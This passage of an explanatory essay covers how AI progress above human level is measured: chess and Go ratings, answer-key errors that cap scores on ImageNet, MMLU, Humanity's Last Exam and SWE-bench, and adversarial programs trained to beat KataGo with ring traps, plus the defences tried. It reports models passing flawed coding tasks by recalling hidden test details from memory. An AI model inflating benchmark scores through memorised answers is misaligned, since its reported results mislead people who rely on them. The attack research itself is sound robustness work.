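The share of draws also depends heavily on the conditions. RamaChess' *Stockfish 18 vs Leela* lists 968 games from an online engine championship. Stockfish won 262, Leela won 100, and 606 (63%) were draws, which gives Stockfish a lead of 59 rating points. The same kinds of engine tied 20–20 on the Swedish list.

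To see how much a high draw rate can hide, suppose programs A and B draw 98% of their games from the normal starting position, and every decisive game comes from one losing mistake that the other side exploits.

| A wins, per 100 games | B wins, per 100 games | B's losing mistakes for each one by A | A's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1.82 | 0.18 | 10 | 5.7 |
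| 2 | 0 | no mistakes by A | 6.9 |

In the third row, A scores 49 points from draws and 1.82 from wins, or 50.82%, so its lead is 400 × log₁₀(50.82/49.18), or 5.7 rating points. B makes ten times as many losing mistakes as A, but the rating difference is smaller than the margin of error on many rating lists. While the draw rate stays at 98%, A's lead cannot exceed 7 rating points, however much A improves.

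The same tenfold difference gives a much larger Elo lead when mistakes are common. If A won 50% of the games, lost 5% and drew the rest, it would lead by 168 points. A fall in Elo gains near the top is therefore weak evidence that programmers have stopped reducing mistakes, though it does mean fewer of the remaining mistakes lose games.

### Guesses about perfect Go

Go with 7.5 points of komi has no draws, so Elo gaps can keep growing close to perfect play. Handicap stones give a better idea of the remaining distance.

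In 2020 moha, in *Strength as error distribution*, tried to estimate it from KataGo's own uncertainty. If a player's losses on each move are independent and roughly exponential, their average equals their standard deviation. Over n moves the total loss grows n times, but its standard deviation grows only √n times, so

average total loss = √n × standard deviation of the total loss

KataGo's estimated chance of winning changed by about 12.5 percentage points when komi changed by two points, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points for each player. Multiplying this by the square root of the 150 moves each player makes, which is about 12, gives an average loss of just over 50 points, or about 3.8 stones. Another poster in the thread had estimated 3.5 stones by measuring how many points KataGo gained from searching more.

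The assumption that losses are independent is doubtful, as moha acknowledged, because a program that misunderstands a position may make several related mistakes. The figures also describe KataGo in 2020 with the short searches it used in training. Two other estimates are much lower. Nate Morse more recently guessed 7 to 14 points, and a poster in 2020 thought top programs lost only about 10 points per game.

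These guesses imply very different amounts of room for improvement. If two stones is a fair handicap between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo, and KataGo is between half a stone and 3.8 stones from perfect play, then Shin is 2.5 to 5.8 stones from perfect play, and KataGo has covered between a third and four-fifths of that distance. Go Seigen was supposedly confident that he could beat God with three stones, which fits the low end of the range for Shin.

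The remaining gap to perfect play could still be large in Elo. A third poster, gennan, noted that if Black passes on the first move, which gives up about one stone, KataGo's estimate of Black's chances of winning falls from 44% to 6.2%, equivalent to a loss of 430 Elo points. At that rate, 3.5 stones would be worth about 1,500 points and half a stone more than 200. David Wu, KataGo's developer, replied that a pass would probably lose more Elo in normal match conditions, where the program searches further.

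### Slowing at the ceiling or at the human level

Checkers is the only major game here in which progress seemed to slow near the level of the best human. By 1996, soon after Chinook had caught up with Tinsley, its developers were finding that deeper search brought little benefit. But Tinsley played so close to perfectly that this slowdown would be expected whether or not the human level had any effect on progress.

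Games with more room for improvement above human level can help distinguish between the two explanations. In limit poker, programs removed nearly all their remaining exploitability after beating professionals, and progress ended only because there was almost none left to remove. In chess, gains on the Swedish rating list shrank once programs were more than 600 points above the human record. By then, draws were so common that ratings could barely rise. Go programs have more room to improve than chess programs, measured in Elo, and KataGo was still improving in 2026, a decade after programs passed the best humans.

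In these games, progress slowed as programs approached perfect play or the limit of what results could show, rather than when they passed the best humans. Poker provides the strongest evidence because perfect play has a known exploitability of zero, so a program's distance from it can be measured. The evidence from chess and Go is weaker because nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play.

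## How wrong labels and measurement error limit the scores that can be recorded

The rules of a game determine who won, but most other tests need an answer key, and the people or laboratory instruments that supply the answers are sometimes wrong. Wrong or disputable answers in the key, which researchers call label noise, limit the score that even a flawless system can get. Because people write most keys, this limit is often just above the human level, and scores can level off there while the systems are still improving.

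### The label ceiling

Suppose a share e of the key is wrong. A flawless system answers every question correctly and loses a mark wherever the key is wrong, so it scores 1 − e. A system with a true error rate t also loses marks for its own mistakes. If those mistakes are equally common on all questions and never coincide with the key's, then

measured error = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − t) = e + (1 − e)t

With e at 6%, halving the true error rate has less and less effect on the measured one.

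| True error | Measured error | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 21.0% | |
| 8% | 13.5% | 36% |
| 4% | 9.8% | 28% |
| 2% | 7.9% | 19% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 12% |

A system that cuts its error rate from 2% to 1% makes half as many mistakes, but its score rises by only one percentage point. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score in this range is about 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the improvement could go unnoticed.

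Errors in the answer key make a machine's lead over human experts look smaller than it is. Suppose individual experts are wrong on 6% of questions, and one expert writes the key. A second expert whose mistakes are independent of the first's scores 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.4%, a measured error of 11.6%. A flawless machine has a measured error of 6%, only about half the human's. If the two experts tend to make the same mistakes, the machine's lead looks smaller still, because on those questions the human's wrong answer is marked correct and the machine's right answer is marked wrong.

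In principle, testers can correct a score for noise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula for answers that people have marked right or wrong:

r = sθ + a(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (r − a) / (s − a)

Suppose a system's measured accuracy is 93%, and the markers accept 94% of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones. Its true accuracy is then 98.9%. But if the testers only know that the markers accept between 93% and 95% of correct answers, the true accuracy could be anything from 97.9% to 100%. Near the ceiling, a rough estimate of the marking error rate is therefore little help, and testers have to find and correct the individual marking errors.

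### Scoring above the ceiling

A system can score more than 1 − e if it learns to make the same mistakes as the key. Let m be the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it gives the key's wrong answer, and let t now be its error rate on the other questions. Its score is

(1 − e)(1 − t) + em

Suppose 6% of a test's labels are wrong. A flawless system would score 94%, because its correct answers to the mislabelled questions would be marked wrong. A system that missed 1% of the correctly labelled questions but matched the wrong label on 40% of the mislabelled ones would score 95.5%, even though at least 3.3% of its answers would be wrong.

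This can happen without any cheating. If people labelled the training examples in the same way as the test, both contain the same kinds of mistakes, and a system that learns those mistakes in training will score higher on the test. It can also happen because the training data includes the test's questions and answers.

### ImageNet

The best-studied case is ImageNet, whose standard test contains 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. The team that built it searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked people whether each picture showed that class. Someone asked whether a picture shows a quill may say yes to a feather boa. A picture of a desk may also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but only one of the four labels counts as correct.

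The best-known human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that this annotator practised on the classes, then labelled 1,500 images with five guesses per image. A second annotator got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample. GoogLeNet, the program that won that year's contest, also missed 30 of the roughly 76 images that the first annotator got wrong. That overlap is far larger than chance would produce, so those 30 images were probably very hard or wrongly labelled.

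*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) relabelled the test with help from six image-recognition programs. The researchers kept the original label where all six programs agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged up to eight candidate labels at a time, and a statistical model combined their answers according to how reliable each person seemed to be. The researchers dropped 3,163 images for which no label was convincing. On the rest, a program's answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

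By this standard, the original labels were correct for only 90.02% of the images. Two programs did slightly better, Noisy Student with 90.55% and BiT-L with 90.54%. So by 2020, the best programs predicted people's considered judgments better than the original labels did.

Noise in the original labels also exaggerated some of the progress. Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.83 percentage points on the original labels but by only 0.01 on the new ones. Among the weaker half of the programs Beyer and colleagues tested, each point gained on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half.

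Most pictures in the class "desktop computer", for example, also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a program that chose at random among the correct labels would match the answer key 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time because it had learned which of several correct labels the key was likely to contain. Its score on this class is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognises objects.

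Other audits found the same problem. Shankar and colleagues (2020) relabelled 20,000 of the images and found more than one valid label for roughly 20% of them, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a later review of one program's remaining mistakes, which found that nearly half were valid alternative labels. But even the most advanced programs made many mistakes that human reviewers could easily identify, so the labels were not the only thing limiting scores.

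In the most recent and most thorough audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators and relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have more than one valid label. Some corrections took research. For example, the annotators established that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

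Leaving out images with no valid class, the original label is wrong for 4,150 of 48,114 images, so a flawless program could match at most 91.4% of the original labels. The program EVA-02 matches 91.33%, even though it gets 8.6% of the same images wrong by the new labels. Correct answers on images whose original label is right can account for at most 42,570 of its 43,943 matches. The remaining matches, nearly 1,400, must be answers that the new annotators rejected, and they cover about a third of the images whose original label is wrong.

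EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet's training pictures, whose labels contain similar errors. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was not specialised for ImageNet. With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's rises by only 0.05 percentage points. The original labels therefore inflated EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 by about five points.

### Other test sets and their rankings

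Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. They used confident learning, in which a trained program flags an item if it gives another class an unusually high probability. People then checked the flagged items. The researchers found errors in an average of at least 3.3% of items. The true rate could be higher because the method can't flag a wrong label that the program also predicts.

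Correcting these errors did not change the programs' ranking. One would expect this if the programs were still well below the ceiling, or if the errors lowered all their scores by about the same amount. Corrections are more likely to change a ranking when the leading programs have similar scores, as Noisy Student and BiT-L did.

Speech recognition shows how much a human baseline can depend on how testers measure it. In 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. On calls between strangers, the system got 5.8% of words wrong and the professionals 5.9%. On calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.0% and 11.3%. A year later, IBM researchers repeated the human test with several transcribers and more quality checks. Their best transcriber got 5.1% and 6.8% of words wrong on the two sets of calls.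 The second figure was 40% lower than the one Microsoft had measured for humans, because people worked more carefully.

The reference transcripts used to score both people and machines also contain mistakes. Researchers at the Linguistic Data Consortium, a major producer of speech data, found that two careful transcribers of telephone conversations disagreed on 4.1–4.5% of words. If each transcriber is responsible for half of the disagreements, about 2% of the words in a transcript are wrong or disputable, and a flawless system would show an error rate of about 2%. The true error rate of Microsoft's system would then be closer to 4% than to the measured 5.8%. This estimate leaves out words that both transcribers misheard in the same way.

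### Examinations for language models

Errors are also common in the tests that researchers give to language models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from law to virology. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, tracing them to their original sources where possible. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty. In about a third, the answer key was wrong, and others were unclear or had several correct answers.

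The 93.5% ceiling on MMLU is approximate, because a model can still guess or recall the expected answer to an unclear question. On faulty questions in law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key as often as they did on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that those models had been trained on the questions.

Gema and colleagues also report changes in ranking, but the evidence for these is weaker than it looks. One version of Meta's Llama model ranked 16th on all the virology questions and tied for first on the sound ones. But only 43 virology questions were sound, and the top and bottom of the new list of ten models differ by just three correct answers.

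GPQA consists of difficult science questions. Experts in each question's field agreed with the answer key on 65% of questions, or 74% after setting aside mistakes they later recognised. The remaining quarter could be bad questions or gaps in the experts' knowledge. GPQA Diamond, the version that AI developers usually report, has 198 questions on which the experts mostly agreed with the key. Five wrong answers in that key would lower the score of a model that answered every question correctly by about 2.5 points.

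Scores on a test like this can also vary for reasons unrelated to the answer key. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the research group Epoch AI's work on the software that runs such tests. Software packages differ in how they word the questions and in their settings for how randomly the model answers. The same model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% depending on these choices. Many claims that one model has overtaken another, or has passed human experts, rest on differences smaller than six percentage points.

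Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, and its selection process favored questions with wrong answer keys. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they accepted a question only if leading models failed to answer it. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models answer 70% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong key. Out of 100 submissions, the filter keeps all 5 wrongly keyed questions but only 28.5 of the 95 sound ones, so about 15% of the accepted questions have wrong keys.

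Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that experts at FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found that published research directly contradicted 29% ± 3.7 points of the biology and chemistry answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

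Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because the available experts couldn't settle them. Many revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores. The table compares four models' scores on the text-only questions before and after the revisions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Questions with a changed wording or answer, original | Same questions, revised |
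|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The gain on all questions is about a quarter of the gain on the changed ones, which implies that Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the questions. If the changes are right, a flawless system would probably score less than 80% on the original exam. The models' ranking stays the same, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from 7.1 points to 4.9.

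Some of the improvement may come from how Zhai and colleagues made their revisions. They used language models to cross-check answers and suggest repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. The revised key could therefore lean slightly towards answers that models tend to give.

### Programming tests

Programming benchmarks grade answers by running software instead of using an answer key. SWE-bench gives a system a real bug report from an open-source Python project, then checks the system's fix by running tests that it can't see. The project's developers wrote many of these tests to check their own solution.

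In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned version of SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The review found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

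Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a system that always wrote correct code but never guessed a hidden requirement would score about 83.6%. The best models scored less than three points below that. From the graph alone, AI programming might have seemed to be levelling off.

But models could also score above the ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced a parameter mentioned only in the hidden tests. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original fixes from memory. Anthropic later reported a score of 93.9%, which would require passing more than 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. Either its model had learned or guessed many hidden requirements, or some of the tasks were easier than the auditors thought.

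OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, but by September it labelled the test "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but it had the same problem. The day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable. In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Automated agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while teams of five engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

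The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, which raises scores. If only the other broken tasks are counted, the ceiling was about 76% in both of OpenAI's reviews, so the best model had again passed it. Most of the tasks are sound, so much of the 57-point rise must be real improvement. But the last few points, which would show whether progress was slowing, are the least reliable evidence of programming ability.

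### Laboratory measurements

In many scientific tasks, instruments supply the answers, and repeated measurements of the same thing differ. Let T be the true value and E a random measurement error that is unrelated to T, so that the recorded value is X = T + E. The measurement's reliability, R, is the share of the variation in X that comes from real differences:

R = Var(T) / Var(X)

A perfect predictor outputs T itself. Its correlation with the recorded values is

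corr(T, X) = Cov(T, T + E) / (σ_T σ_X) = σ_T² / (σ_T σ_X) = σ_T / σ_X = √R

The covariance of T with T + E equals the variance of T, because E is unrelated to T. No system that predicts without knowing the random errors can have a correlation with T + E higher than √R.

Two separate measurements of the same things correlate less well with each other than a perfect predictor correlates with either one, because both measurements contain errors. If the correlation between the measurements, R, is 0.81, a perfect predictor correlates with each at 0.90. A program can therefore agree with an experiment better than a second experiment does, but only within a narrow range, in this case between 0.81 and 0.90.

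These are roughly the figures for published data on how tightly drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Chemists express binding strength on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference. In 2012 Christian Kramer and colleagues compared different laboratories' measurements of the same molecule and protein. They estimated that the experimental error had a standard deviation of 0.54 units, a factor of about 3.5 in binding strength. For large collections of such data, they put the highest possible squared correlation at 0.81, a correlation of 0.90.

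The ceiling is much lower when the molecules resemble one another, as they do when chemists refine a single drug candidate. If the recorded values have a standard deviation of only 0.7 units, R is 1 − 0.54²/0.7², or 0.40, and a perfect predictor can't exceed a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 0.6 would then be almost as good as possible, though it would look mediocre to someone unaware of the noise.

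Prediction errors behave like the label errors in the first table. If a program's typical true error is t, its measured error is √(t² + 0.54²). Halving t from 0.50 to 0.25 units reduces the measured error only from 0.74 to 0.60.

In protein structure prediction, a program has come close to this kind of limit. In CASP14, a 2020 contest, teams predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences before the experimental structures were public. The main score, out of 100, measures how many of a protein's atoms a prediction places close to where the experiment found them. The organisers informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4. Its typical error in backbone position was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

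Most of the remaining error probably came from AlphaFold's predictions rather than the experiments. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues found that structures of the same protein from different crystals typically differed by 0.6 ångström, while AlphaFold's predictions differed from experimental structures by 1.0 ångström. If each experiment contributes equally to the 0.6, its own error is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. AlphaFold's error is then √(1.0² − 0.42²), or about 0.91, so removing the experimental error would reduce the difference by less than a tenth.

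Terwilliger and colleagues also compared both kinds of structure with the original X-ray data, which show where a crystal's electrons are. The experimental structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with those data, and AlphaFold's predictions averaged 0.56. Comparing a prediction with the X-ray data is a better test than comparing it with another finished structure, because the prediction could turn out to be more accurate than the experimenters' own model. For most proteins in the study, the prediction was less accurate.

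### Detecting progress above the human level

Correcting the answer key raises the highest score that a perfect system can record. If a review reduces the share of wrong answers in the key from 6% to 1%, a system that halves its true error from 2% to 1% reduces its measured error by a third instead of an eighth. A review can take little work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked only the questions that at most one language model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions in a high school statistics exam.

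This shortcut misses wrong labels when the models make the same mistake. Beyer and colleagues kept the original labels of about 25,000 images without further review because the models agreed with them.

Reviewers can also use programs to correct their own mistakes. In an earlier study by Volkov and colleagues, trained annotators looked again at difficult images on which they had disagreed with the language model GPT-4o. About half the time, they accepted its answer or added it to their own. An answer key written by people and programs together can be better than one written by people alone, so it can be used to detect systems that are somewhat better than any single annotator. This method fails when nobody can tell who is right, as with the 689 unresolved questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

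Asking several experts quickly reduces random mistakes. If each expert is independently wrong 6% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong at most about 1% of the time. Averaging four measurements of equal quality would raise the reliability of the binding data from 0.81 to 0.94, and the highest possible correlation from 0.90 to 0.97. But a vote doesn't help when most experts share the same misconception, and a system that gave the correct answer would still lose marks.

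Proof checkers and other programs can check answers that no human could have found. A proof checker verifies every step mechanically, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance. This is one reason language models' progress is easiest to see on tasks with checkable answers. The problem still has to be stated correctly, and SWE-bench is an example of software checking something slightly different from the task. Once systems solve every problem in a fixed set, the set can no longer measure improvement, and testers need harder problems.

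People can also judge answers directly, without an answer key, either one at a time or side by side. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review fixes written by AI and the original human fixes for the same bugs. The maintainers would have rejected many AI fixes that had passed the automatic tests. METR could use their reviews of the human fixes to account for how strict they were.

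People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written themselves, so direct judgments can detect some progress above the human level. But judges' mistakes also limit the scores that can be recorded. If judges pick the worse of two answers 20% of the time, even a flawless system wins only 80% of comparisons. On the Elo scale that is a lead of 241 points, and further improvement could not increase it. The rules of chess and Go determine the winner of each game without error, so ratings there could record much larger leads.

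## Attacks that make superhuman Go programs lose

A program's rating reflects its average results against a pool of opponents, nearly all of whom are trying to play well. It can have a very high rating and still have a serious weakness that ordinary opponents never find. In limit poker, researchers could calculate how much a program would lose to the best possible counter-strategy. Go is far too large for that calculation, so researchers instead train a second program to beat the first. The best possible attacker would win at least as often as this second program does.

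Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built a program to attack KataGo, a Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their program lost to beginners, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any human.

### How the attack works

The attacking program learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Its search also differed in using KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies when looking ahead. This let it plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo would make and a sensible opponent would not. It began by playing randomly against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it improved.

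The first attack exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacking program got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules it had trained with. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but failed once KataGo used 32 search steps per move. Discover's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* quoted the researchers as saying that search might be a viable defence.

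Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which found a much more robust method. It relies on capturing a connected group of stones, which a player does by occupying every empty point next to the group. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. It often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before it loses the ring and the game.

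David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information around a ring of stones, counts the same empty points several times, and so rates the stones as very safe. Wang and colleagues found that changing the colour of a single stone to break a ring greatly changed KataGo's evaluation, even when it barely affected the real position. This shows that the ring matters, but it doesn't prove Wu's explanation.

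More search helps KataGo, but not enough.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman when it searches more than about 128 steps per move. Searching ten million steps takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

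People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo lost one of three games even with a two-stone handicap in his favour.

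### Why beginners beat the attacking program

The attacker's win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of 623 Elo points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo with 4,096 search steps would be rated about 5,120 on a scale where the best human has reached 3,877. The attacker's lead would put it at about 5,750. But in over 2,300 public games on KGS, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

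Elo gives each player one number, so it can't describe a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The attacker learned to beat KataGo but not to play Go well in general. Its opening moves are so poor that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker then gives up much of the board while it prepares a trap. A beginner who doesn't fall into the trap keeps the lead. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

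The attacker was built to predict its human opponents' moves as if they played like KataGo, which may have made it lose some games. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, because the attack often worked poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

One very early version of KataGo, playing without search, resisted some of the later attacks better than stronger versions did. It seemed to make many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to spoil the trap. Training did help against simpler attacks. A version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, also playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. The final version lost at most 45% of its games to any simple attack the researchers tried.

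### Three defences

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first only 0.08% of its self-play games started from them. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 400 of its test games against KataGo with search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network. Wu added positions from that attack to the training data, and the attacker's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Another attacker then won 75% of games against the same network. All these attacks used rings whose shapes differed in small ways that humans would find unimportant.

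They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would needlessly give up two stones, apparently playing as if it could capture one in return, even though a rule against repeating earlier positions made that illegal. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps but did much worse when it searched more.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence themselves. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker won 59% of its games at 4,096 steps. Training KataGo to resist known attacks took 282 days of computing on one graphics processor, while training attackers to find new weaknesses took 5,114.

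Two more attackers trained against the final defender but not its intermediate versions. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 steps, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave the defender some protection, but lowered its ordinary strength by about 107 Elo points.

The third defence was a different network design. At the time, KataGo used convolutional networks, which mainly combine information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. It learned only from its own games, reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 search steps and won two of three games against professionals. At 512 steps it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had not trained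 against it. An attacker trained against it won far more often.

The table gives the win rate of the best attacker trained against each defended program, at high levels of search. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 steps.

| Defence | KataGo's or the transformer's search steps | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
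| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did raise the computing power needed for an attack. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network used about three times as much, counting all its earlier training, as one that won 94% of its games against the undefended KataGo. But none of the programs met the researchers' standard of "human robustness". A program fails this standard if a person of ordinary skill, asked to take over at the right moments, would reliably and knowingly do much better. In the games that the attackers won, even an amateur could have made the saving move almost every time.

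These results are for networks up to May 2024. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and its site lists no test of the new networks against ring attacks. The earlier transformer result is a reason to doubt that the new design alone removes the weakness. But that transformer was much weaker than KataGo and had no ring positions added to its training, so it is a poor guide to how the current networks would do.

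### Did the ratings overstate what the programs had learned?

The programs misjudged rings, a shape that beginners can learn to handle, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were never superhuman. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, and someone had to construct them to make the programs fail, so the failure may not diminish their results in ordinary games. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals had used it, before anyone found a consistent way to exploit this weakness.

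The attacker trained on KataGo also beat two other programs that learned through self-play, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but Wang and colleagues point out that even the best humans almost never win such games, and the attacker was still predicting KataGo's moves. Humans could adapt to each program and did better. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it was using 100,000 search steps per move, and other players used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The programs all seem to have failed to learn the same general idea, perhaps because self-play rarely produced positions that required it.

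If KataGo were only overlooking a few moves, looking further ahead should fix the problem, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Pelrine's analysis of ten lost positions, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them when it had 500,000 search steps instead of 1,600. But the researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million steps per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion steps.

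Extra search improves KataGo's results against the attacker much more slowly than it improves KataGo's ordinary strength. Based on win rates, going from 4,096 steps to 10 million cuts the attacker's lead from 623 Elo points to 164, or about 41 points per doubling. Wang and colleagues estimate that a doubling adds roughly 150 points in games between ordinary versions of KataGo. The comparison is rough because the longest search was tested in only 50 games and ran many searches in parallel, which makes each step less useful.

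The ratings therefore measured strength in ordinary games accurately but predicted the worst case poorly. KataGo's lead over professionals did not depend on how it judged rings, and Shin's two wins with a handicap did not appear to exploit this weakness. But the failures are rare only while opponents don't know about them. Once Pelrine had learned the method, he could cause one in nearly every game.

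A perfect player would have no such weakness, so the gap between average and worst-case play must eventually close. This may already be happening on small boards. Tseng and colleagues' attackers could not make their usual traps work on boards smaller than 11×11, and Wu considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved. On the full board, KataGo can be far stronger than the best humans on average and still be far from perfect.

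### What a similar weakness in chess would look like

A comparable attacker in chess would start from a normal position, regularly beat a full-strength engine even when the engine had plenty of time, and lose to ordinary players. Finding a position that the engine misjudges would not be enough, because an opponent also has to reach that position against the engine's best play. Leela's odds programs don't qualify because, although they are good at exploiting human mistakes, they are also very strong players.

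Wang and colleagues left other games to future work, so their results don't show whether chess engines have a similar weakness. Leela would be a natural first target, since its design is close to KataGo's. Stockfish may be harder to trap because it examines far more positions. Draws would also make a weakness harder to see in the win rate. But an attacker that regularly drew with Stockfish and lost to club players would be strong evidence of a weakness, even if it never beat Stockfish.

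## Systems that learn from human examples, including language models

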